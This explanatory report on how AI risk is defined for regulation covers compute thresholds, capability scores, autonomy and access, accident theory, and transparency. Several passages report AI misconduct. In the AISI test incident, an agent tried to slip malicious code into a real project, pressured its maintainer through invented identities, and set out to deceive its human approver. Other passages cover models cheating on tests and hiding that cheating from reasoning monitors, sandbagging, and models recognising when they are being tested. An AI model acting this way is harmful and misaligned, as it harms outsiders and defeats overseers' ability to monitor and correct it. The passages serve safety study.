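Outsiders would struggle to catch this. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates for models above 10²⁵ FLOP as high-precision. When it checked its method of inferring compute from test results, the typical error was a factor of 2.2. The method put the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. A regulator can demand the real figures from a company, but it first has to suspect that the company should be reporting them.

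### How many models are above each line

No published count is fully up to date, but the available figures show how fast the categories are growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold used in several American laws. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast the number above the European threshold.

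| Training compute | Models counted | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 by May 2025 | None given |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, with 22 more uncertain | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | The first in February 2025 | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by 2030 |

The forecast for the start of 2027 is very uncertain, ranging from about 10 models in Epoch AI's more cautious scenario to about 80 in its most aggressive one. These projections count only notable models and treat all versions from one training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

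The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated when training compute grows this quickly. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, was trained with about 46 times the compute that triggers the Act's presumption. A model that barely reaches 10²⁵ FLOP today is therefore well behind the leaders, yet its provider must either accept the duties or argue that they should not apply. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the July 2026 version still has the original number.

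Raising the threshold would make sense only if the aim is to cover just the most advanced models. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI": models at the cutting edge, and models above a certain level of danger. The first group changes as the technology advances, while the second grows as more models pass a fixed level. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one, but a law that covered only the most advanced models would eventually stop covering it. Toner and Fist preferred the first meaning because the newest models are the least understood, but the second makes more sense for a danger that people already understand.

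### Definitions based on capability

Several proposals would replace or supplement compute with a description of what a model can do. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered general models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Its examples included making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons, and escaping human control through deception. This definition is more closely tied to harm than a compute threshold is, but a company could not easily tell whether its model met it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order therefore used 10²⁶ FLOP as a temporary threshold until officials wrote a more exact definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP.

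An early version of a 2024 Californian bill combined the two approaches. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model that a developer could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second criterion would have covered efficient models, such as distilled ones. Legislators later replaced it with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the bill instead of widening it. The governor vetoed the final version.

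Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed a more exact test for the Act's second step. An evaluator runs a model on several public tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then finds the weights that best summarise how models differ across the tests. The weighted total is the model's score:

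score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Each b is a test result and each w is its weight. A model has high-impact capabilities if its score reaches that of a reference model. The approach relies on earlier research in which three such scores accounted for 97% of the variation in language models' test results. If a few numbers describe most of the differences between models, the exact choice of tests should matter less.

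Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example reference and recommended reviewing the tests and the reference every six months. Without updates, a definition based on GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, would now cover many models that are far from the most advanced. To save effort, the researchers would excuse a model from the full set of tests if it did badly on individual ones. This creates an incentive to do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, so the proposal also includes measures against it.

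The Center for Data Innovation wants the US Congress to give a similar job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The federal body would write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm, with advice from industry, and update it regularly. This would at least focus the tests on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid, which scores in school mathematics do little to predict.

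Capability scores, unlike training compute, also depend on how the model is tested. Tools such as a calculator can raise a model's score, so Burden and colleagues want evaluators to decide in advance which ones to allow. Evaluators must also check whether the questions have leaked into the training data, because a good score may then reflect only memorization. A company and a regulator could both test the same model honestly and disagree about its status, but they would be much less likely to disagree about a count of operations.

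### The missing link to harm

*Recital 111* says that thresholds and tests should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and its systemic risk. The evidence so far concerns only the first two. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several layers of proxies easily drift from their purpose.

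The generality tests measure ability directly instead of inferring it from training compute, but any link from ability to harm must still be inferred. In the research that Burden and colleagues build on, the ability scores predicted which new questions a model would answer correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the predicted chance of success was higher for the first at least 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the scores measure ability, but the research did not try to predict harm. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models by systemic risk.

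To check either measure against harm, researchers would need records of what different models did in comparable jobs. They could, for example, compare welfare offices that used different models to rank similar claims, and see whether wrongly delayed payments rose or fell with the models' scores or training compute. If they didn't match the jobs and the number of people affected, they might blame a model's generality for harm that occurred because more people used it. Even a careful study of this kind would provide little evidence about biological weapons or loss of control, because regulators want to prevent those harms before there are enough cases to count.

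The link may also vary by harm. Toner and Fist observed that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not arise mainly from the most advanced systems. A measure designed to pick out those systems may therefore predict such harms poorly, even if it predicts catastrophic ones well.

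## The case that autonomy and access to other systems decide the risk

A test of ability shows what a model could do, but a model that only gives advice changes nothing until a person acts on the advice. People who consider autonomy the main source of risk therefore argue that a general model is far safer when someone has to approve its actions. A welfare caseworker can ignore a mistaken recommendation, but if the system stops payments itself, a family may not find out until they try to withdraw money.

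On this view, the most dangerous AI systems combine a lot of autonomy with a lot of access, meaning the accounts, files, networks and machines that a system can act on. A program that sorts a folder of photographs without asking anyone is autonomous but has hardly any access. A program that prepares bank transfers has a lot of access, but if a manager has to sign them, it has little autonomy.

### General ability without a general agent

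In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could get the benefits of general ability without building a general agent. Earlier studies of very advanced AI had usually imagined a single mind-like system pursuing its goals. Drexler started instead from what AI developers produce, which is mostly services that perform particular tasks. As developers automate more of their own work, they can create new services faster, until the collection covers nearly any task people want done. The collection would then be generally intelligent, although each service would do only its own job.

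One of his examples is a translation program, which may need to know a great deal about the world, for instance to work out whether the "seal" in a letter is an animal or a stamp. It might one day translate better than any human, but its task would still be only to translate. On this account, developers can keep even a knowledgeable service safe by limiting its task, information and resources.

Drexler also expected oversight to be less of a burden than people feared. He thought basic AI research could move quickly while people guided and monitored it from outside. For services that affect the world directly, he considered human oversight a benefit. For example, a city that wanted a new bridge could get several designs from one service, use competing services to check them for faults, and let its engineers choose.

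He warned that services could still empower bad actors, lead to seductive and addictive products, and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. He also wanted more research on how to prevent a group of services from behaving like an agent. Such behaviour is hard to rule out. If one service plans a marketing campaign, another writes the emails and a third sends them, with no person involved between the steps, the three together act much like an agent. Customers can also turn a single language model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it run.

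### Where three properties meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system with one or two of these properties can be very useful and still leave people in charge. A system with all three at or above the level of the most able humans could replace people altogether, and Aguirre doubts that anyone could control it. He wants governments to prevent such systems and encourage "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as people can control it. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, so they would have to pay even if they had not been careless.

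The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes regulation based on this idea. The rules would become stricter with each of the three properties that a system has to a high degree.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits |
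| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specification, including a kill switch |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Ban until countries agree to lift it | Ban until countries agree to lift it |

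Strong autonomy means carrying out many-step tasks or complex actions in the world without significant human oversight, as self-driving cars and trading bots do. AlphaFold is better than any human at its task, but it is in tier 1 because it is neither autonomous nor general. OpenAI's GPT-3 was general but made too many mistakes to count as intelligent, so it is also in tier 1. OpenAI's later model o3 is in tier 2.

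The tiers treat the three properties as interchangeable. An incompetent trading bot and GPT-3 would both be in tier 1, although only the bot can lose someone's savings without supervision. The scheme therefore supports the claim that the combination of properties matters, but it gives autonomy no special weight.

A customer can also move a system up a tier. By the Future of Life Institute's definitions, o3 would be in tier 3 if someone connected it to tools and left it to work through long tasks alone. But the rules for training apply before anyone knows which customers will do that. The institute also says that nobody knows how to control a system with all three properties, so its demand for formal proof would amount to a ban for now.

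### Grading autonomy and access separately

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no test with scales for an agent's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity runs from a single goal the agent can pursue directly to goals it generates for itself.

Their scale for autonomy resembles the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0, a system does only what a person tells it to do. At level 2, it handles a range of tasks while someone stands ready to take over, and at level 3 it does most things alone but asks for input on critical decisions. A level 4 system needs no help in certain circumstances, and a level 5 system has no oversight. Control here means a person's power to direct the system, whereas in the grid world with pits it meant how steadily an agent moved.

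Efficacy is the property closest to what other writers call access. It depends on how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people.

| What the agent can do | In a simulation | Through people | In the physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only observe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make minor changes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Make substantial, lasting changes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reshape its surroundings | 3 | 4 | 5 |

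Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same score, 3, to an agent that can make only minor changes in the physical world and to one that can make substantial changes through people. They stress that the same underlying model can have very different scores depending on its tools and surroundings. This is close to the argument about the setting of use, except that they grade a model's connections as well as its job.

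The table has no obvious place for the welfare office's system if it stops payments by itself, because it would have a real effect on a family without working through people or touching physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guidance and suggest that speed and reversibility might be worth adding, which would help with cases like this one.

A system can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less. The two researchers therefore consider level 5 undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and its behaviour reliably matches what people want.

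### Why the pause for approval matters

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of industrial accidents helps explain what people lose when they stop approving each step. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that two features make serious accidents unavoidable in some technologies. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that the system has no slack, so a change in one part affects the next before anyone can intervene.

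The typical accident begins with several small failures, each of which has a backup, but the designers did not anticipate how the failures would combine. Such accidents follow from the structure of the system, so replacing one faulty part will not prevent them all. They may still be rare, and Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that "normal" does not mean frequent in this theory.

The welfare office could have an accident of this kind. Suppose the tax office sends it a file with some incomes missing. A backup program fills the gaps with last year's figures. A fraud checker flags claimants whose reported incomes don't match those figures, and the payment system stops paying everyone who is flagged. Each program does what its designers intended, but together they cut off families who have done nothing wrong.

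Two of the programs in this example are safeguards. Perrow claims that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Autonomy tightens the coupling. If the gaps affect 3% of the office's 100,000 claimants, a system that acts alone could stop 3,000 payments overnight. If caseworkers had to approve each stoppage and could handle 200 a day, at most 200 claimants would lose money on the first day, and somebody would probably question the sudden increase. The system would make the same mistakes in both cases, but requiring approval would give the office time to notice them.

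Perrow's theory is hard to test because it gives little indication of how often such accidents will happen. Other researchers have responded by studying organisations that run dangerous technologies with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They credit the low number of accidents to constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small errors, and a culture in which the people nearest to a problem can halt the work. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), writers on health care cite this high-reliability research more often than Perrow's more pessimistic theory. Some safety engineers criticise both schools, arguing that high-reliability researchers underrate the difficulties and that Perrow wrongly assumes nobody can manage them.

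High-reliability research suggests that organisations could run autonomous AI safely, but not easily. The successful organisations it describes depend on people who have the time to notice a small error and the authority to stop work. An office that lets a system act alone has to provide both by other means, such as live monitoring, spending limits or a delay before any payment goes through.

### A test that reached real people

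In July 2026 a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, showed what AI agents can do with broad access and little supervision. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave them access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before.

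One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. It also sent messages and files to real people, and left notes that later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The unsanctioned activity went on for up to three days before general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

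The internet connection was already open, so the agent did not have to break out. Other incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 began differently. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had escaped their containment, while Anthropic's and Meta's tests had been online by accident. He saw a lack of monitoring as the common failure. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A plan that relies on limiting a system's access therefore also depends on people setting those limits correctly.

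The seven models in the British test behaved differently under similar conditions, so access does not fully explain their behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are only a rough guide to the models' dispositions, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind and a weaker model may not have thought of the same plan.

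Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, studied disposition more directly by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the number of runs with an attack to three in 25.

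The institute also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios, each with an outside target that was off limits.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
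| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they behave as people intend). Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they were better behaved or better at recognising a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.5. That result is also hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

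The reasons in the last column matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because of obstacles such as a website that would not let it open an account. It might have gone further with easier access, so for a model like this, most of the protection comes from restricting access.

Harm of this kind requires both a model disposed to overstep its limits and a connection that lets it. Access looks like the better place to intervene. Engineers can list the open connections and close them, though they sometimes make mistakes, but nobody can yet confirm that a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well outside it. AISI (2026) drew a similar lesson, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

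The incident also gives some reason to doubt that human approval makes a system safe. Requiring a person's approval did stop the attack, but the agent had identified the approver as the obstacle and set out to deceive them. As models become more persuasive, an approver who relies on what the agent says will offer less protection than one who can check the work independently.

### When everyone has an agent

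Agents can also do damage without attacking anyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated situations in which several people's requests compete for something they share. In one, researchers ran jobs of differing importance on the same overnight computing budget. In the others, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, programmers had to merge their work before a deadline, and friends shared a food order or a holiday booking. Sometimes one agent served everyone, and sometimes each person had their own.

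Separate agents did worse than a single agent in all four situations. In the computing budget situation, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. Participation also fell as teams grew. With the smaller model Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, perhaps because no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

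The food orders and bookings look like a case of tight coupling. One person in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of cases, somebody had sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had often not received the message by the time it paid. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. Letting only a lead agent pay hardly helped, at 47%.

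The single agent also acted without human approval, so the study compares ways of dividing work among autonomous agents and does not test autonomy itself. Using one agent for everyone is not an obvious remedy, since its mistakes would affect the whole group. Better instructions also closed the gap between separate agents and the single agent in some situations. At the clinic, rules such as booking an urgent patient before ending the call raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

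Agents that respond alike can produce bad collective results even when each has a clear choice to make. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 agents choose between roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip led agents built on OpenAI's GPT to crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. A similar problem arises when many employers use one screening tool, but agents act directly on the error they share.

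### Whether anyone can choose low autonomy

All these arguments assume that developers and customers can decide how much autonomy to allow. Critics reply that competition leaves them little choice, because a useful tool becomes more useful when nobody has to supervise it. In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends five minutes checking each one. The checking takes 83 hours, about a day's work for ten people, so a rival that lets its agent act alone saves ten salaries. If the next model works twice as fast, there are twice as many actions to check and the saving doubles. Keeping people involved therefore costs more as models become more capable.

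Drexler argued that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He may be right, since a board that chooses a new market once a year loses nothing by taking a week over it. But autonomy can spread widely through routine work before companies hand over strategic decisions. A bank that screens thousands of card payments a minute cannot ask a person about each one, and neither the British incident nor the failed food orders involved a strategic decision.

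Aguirre wants people to choose tools over autonomous systems, but he accepts that companies have a commercial incentive to build autonomous ones. He observed in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind other abilities and that the major companies were putting vast resources into catching up, because the largest profits would come from replacing workers. An organization may also give AI systems more access without commercial pressure. AISI had no competitor to beat, but it gave its agents internet access because they needed tools and the test needed to be realistic. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved.

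If the critics are right, autonomy is more a step between capability and harm than a separate cause of risk. Lawmakers could still intervene by limiting autonomy. A company that keeps people in charge of payments or power grids loses much less if its rivals must do the same, which is one reason Aguirre wants governments to set the limits. However, rivals in countries without such a rule would keep their advantage, and inspectors would have to distinguish caseworkers who read each decision from those who click "approve" without reading.

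## The case that transparency, explainability and accountability decide the risk

People who put transparency, explainability and accountability first expect every system to make mistakes, and they judge a system's risk mainly by whether anyone can see, contest and correct them. For example, a caseworker may click "approve" without reading because the system gives her no explanation to read. If her screen shows only a ranking, she cannot tell whether a family is near the bottom because its claim is weak or because the system misread its income.

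Suppose two welfare offices use the same model to process claims, and each wrongly delays 2,000 claims a year. One office tells claimants why their claims were moved down the queue, decides appeals within a week and publishes its error rate. The other gives no reasons and hears no appeals. The two systems have the same abilities, reach, setting and autonomy, but a mistake costs a family a week's money at the first office and perhaps several months' at the second. The first office can also use appeals to find faults in the system. If most successful appeals come from people with two jobs, staff can check how the system handles a second payslip and fix the problem before next year's claims.

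### From disclosure to correction

Transparency, explainability and accountability don't correct errors by themselves. An organisation has to disclose information, someone with the power to act on it has to read it, and their action has to lead to a change.

| Feature | What people can see | Who has to read it | What the reader must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How the office tested its system and how often it fails | A regulator, researcher or journalist | Order a fix, or embarrass the office into one |
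| Explainability | Why one claim dropped down the queue | The claimant or a caseworker | Appeal, or overrule the system |
| Accountability mechanism | Who must answer for a wrongful delay | An auditor or judge | Restore the payment, or impose a fine |

Losses at each step compound. If each of the four steps works half the time, the office corrects only 125 of its 2,000 errors (2,000 × 0.5⁴). A law that made disclosure perfect would raise that to just 250, because the other three steps would each still fail half the time.

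Publishing a system's faults does sometimes lead companies to fix them. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the companies' new versions and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31% and 23% of these women. The researchers did not choose the named companies at random, so the comparison is not a proper experiment, but it is good evidence that publicity made a difference. The conditions were favourable, since the fault was easy to understand and the embarrassed companies controlled the software.

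### Models simple enough to check

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for explainability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps them secret. Developers often explain a black box's decisions with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objected that these explanations must sometimes be wrong, because a simple model that always matched the black box could replace it. If the simple model matches 90% of the time, one in ten of its explanations is for a decision the black box did not make.

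She wanted organisations to use models that people can understand directly. Her main example was COMPAS, secret commercial software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 100 pieces of information about a person. A program that Rudin helped design learned three rules from Florida records that predict about as well. They predict a new arrest within two years if the defendant is

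- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

A defence lawyer could check this prediction in a minute and would notice if a clerk had typed the wrong age. She could also object that the first rule treats young men differently from young women. If the formula were secret, she would first have to discover that it contained such a rule.

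Rudin considered it mostly a myth that simpler models are less accurate on data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and income, though many developers believe that simpler models are less accurate in general. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require organisations to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

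Her argument fits loan scoring and the ranking of benefit claims, where an office could replace a language model with a short points system. It is much less useful to a law firm that drafts documents, because nobody has built an interpretable model that writes as well as a large language model. Simple rules can also be unfair. If the police arrest people more readily in one district than in another, rules based on earlier offences will reproduce that disparity, although critics can at least see where it enters the rules.

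### What explanations do for the people who see them

Rudin's argument leaves open whether people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 people in all. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to select only favorable results.

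Participants guessed the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some participants saw how much the model added to the price for each fact, such as an extra bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same either way, so any difference in people's guesses came from what they could see.

People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely when the advice was good. People who saw a model's workings were also less likely to notice its large mistakes and worse at correcting them. The model badly overpriced some unusual apartments, such as a small one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. When they drew attention to the unusual features in a later experiment, people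 who saw the workings did no worse than the others.

The participants were online workers with no special knowledge of property. An inspector who studies a model for a week may learn far more from seeing how it works than someone who glances at its workings before each guess. The experiments therefore weaken the case for showing explanations to busy users more than they weaken Rudin's case for models that experts can check.

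A wider review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), also found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved a decision.

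Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. When people were better, the two together usually outperformed either alone, presumably because people knew when to ignore the AI. When the AI was better, people tended to overrule it in the wrong cases. This suggests that the welfare office's caseworkers add most where they already judge claims better than the system does, and that an explanation beside each ranking will not make up for weaker judgment.

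Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation let them check the route quickly. Explanations did not help when checking them took as much work as solving the maze.

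In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A caseworker would probably benefit more from a link to the payslip the system read than from an explanation of why it ranked the claim low.

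### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons are also generated text and may have little to do with what produced the answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations mention what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added irrelevant cues to questions, such as a user's remark that he thought the answer was B. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, these cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read mentioned the cue.

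Newer models reason at length before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, asked models the same questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the model should have mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both are early reasoning models, since replaced by several newer generations, so the percentages are out of date, but the method shows why a plausible explanation is not enough. A claimant who reads that her claim ranked low because of a missing form cannot tell whether the form affected the ranking.

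Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions. When the researchers then penalised the model strongly enough in training for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

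Developers can therefore make stated reasoning less reliable as evidence by the way they use it, and this evidence may be getting weaker. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI reported in its own documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and the monitoring less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The same weakness affects the British institute's tests of attacks on outside targets, because the institute relied on models' stated reasoning to identify why they held back.

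### Seeing a system without governing it

Even a perfectly faithful explanation might change nothing. In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticised the belief that people who can look inside a system will understand it and be able to control it. They listed ten limits of this ideal. For example, information may reach only people with no power to act on it, or an organisation may publish so much that nobody finds the part that matters. Disclosure can also shift supervision to individuals, who must find the documents, understand them and complain. A system may also change soon after someone has described it.

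They concluded that people should hold the staff, rules and institutions around the software to account, as well as the software itself. The welfare office could publish every line of its code and still have no official with the authority to restore a payment. Defenders of transparency can accept this, because most of them want disclosure as a means to oversight. But the criticism does count against laws that require only disclosure.

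Companies that build general-purpose models disclose little about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

| Companies | Average score |
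|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Part of the fall reflects changes to the index. The 2025 edition added companies with low scores and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several indicators harder to satisfy. The new criteria could easily account for Amazon's loss of two points and Anthropic's of five, but Meta's loss of 29 and Mistral's of 37 are harder to explain that way. Some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

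Companies revealed least about their training data and compute, and about how people use their models and with what effects. Someone studying harm would want this information most. Most companies published some tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a reader cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorisation.

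A company can score well on the index and still have a high-risk system. The index gives a point for disclosing water use and another for disclosing an organisation chart, neither of which would help a claimant whose payment stops. Scores also reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those for which the researchers had to gather the information.

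Martino Lena adds that decisions can go unnoticed among the technical details of published documents. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success at the task, as if the model could have done it. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but did not identify it as a decision to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than underestimating them. She wants the EU's AI Office to list the points at which developers make such choices, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them.

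The EU's AI Office can now use new enforcement powers to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In the United States, California requires disclosure from frontier developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a White House task force has given such developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These powers and requirements are too new for anyone to know their effects.

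### New York's experiment with hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit of them, post a summary online and tell applicants that the tools are in use.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

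In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the result.

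For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit (5%) and 13 had posted a notice (3%). By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications, though not all such software falls under the law.

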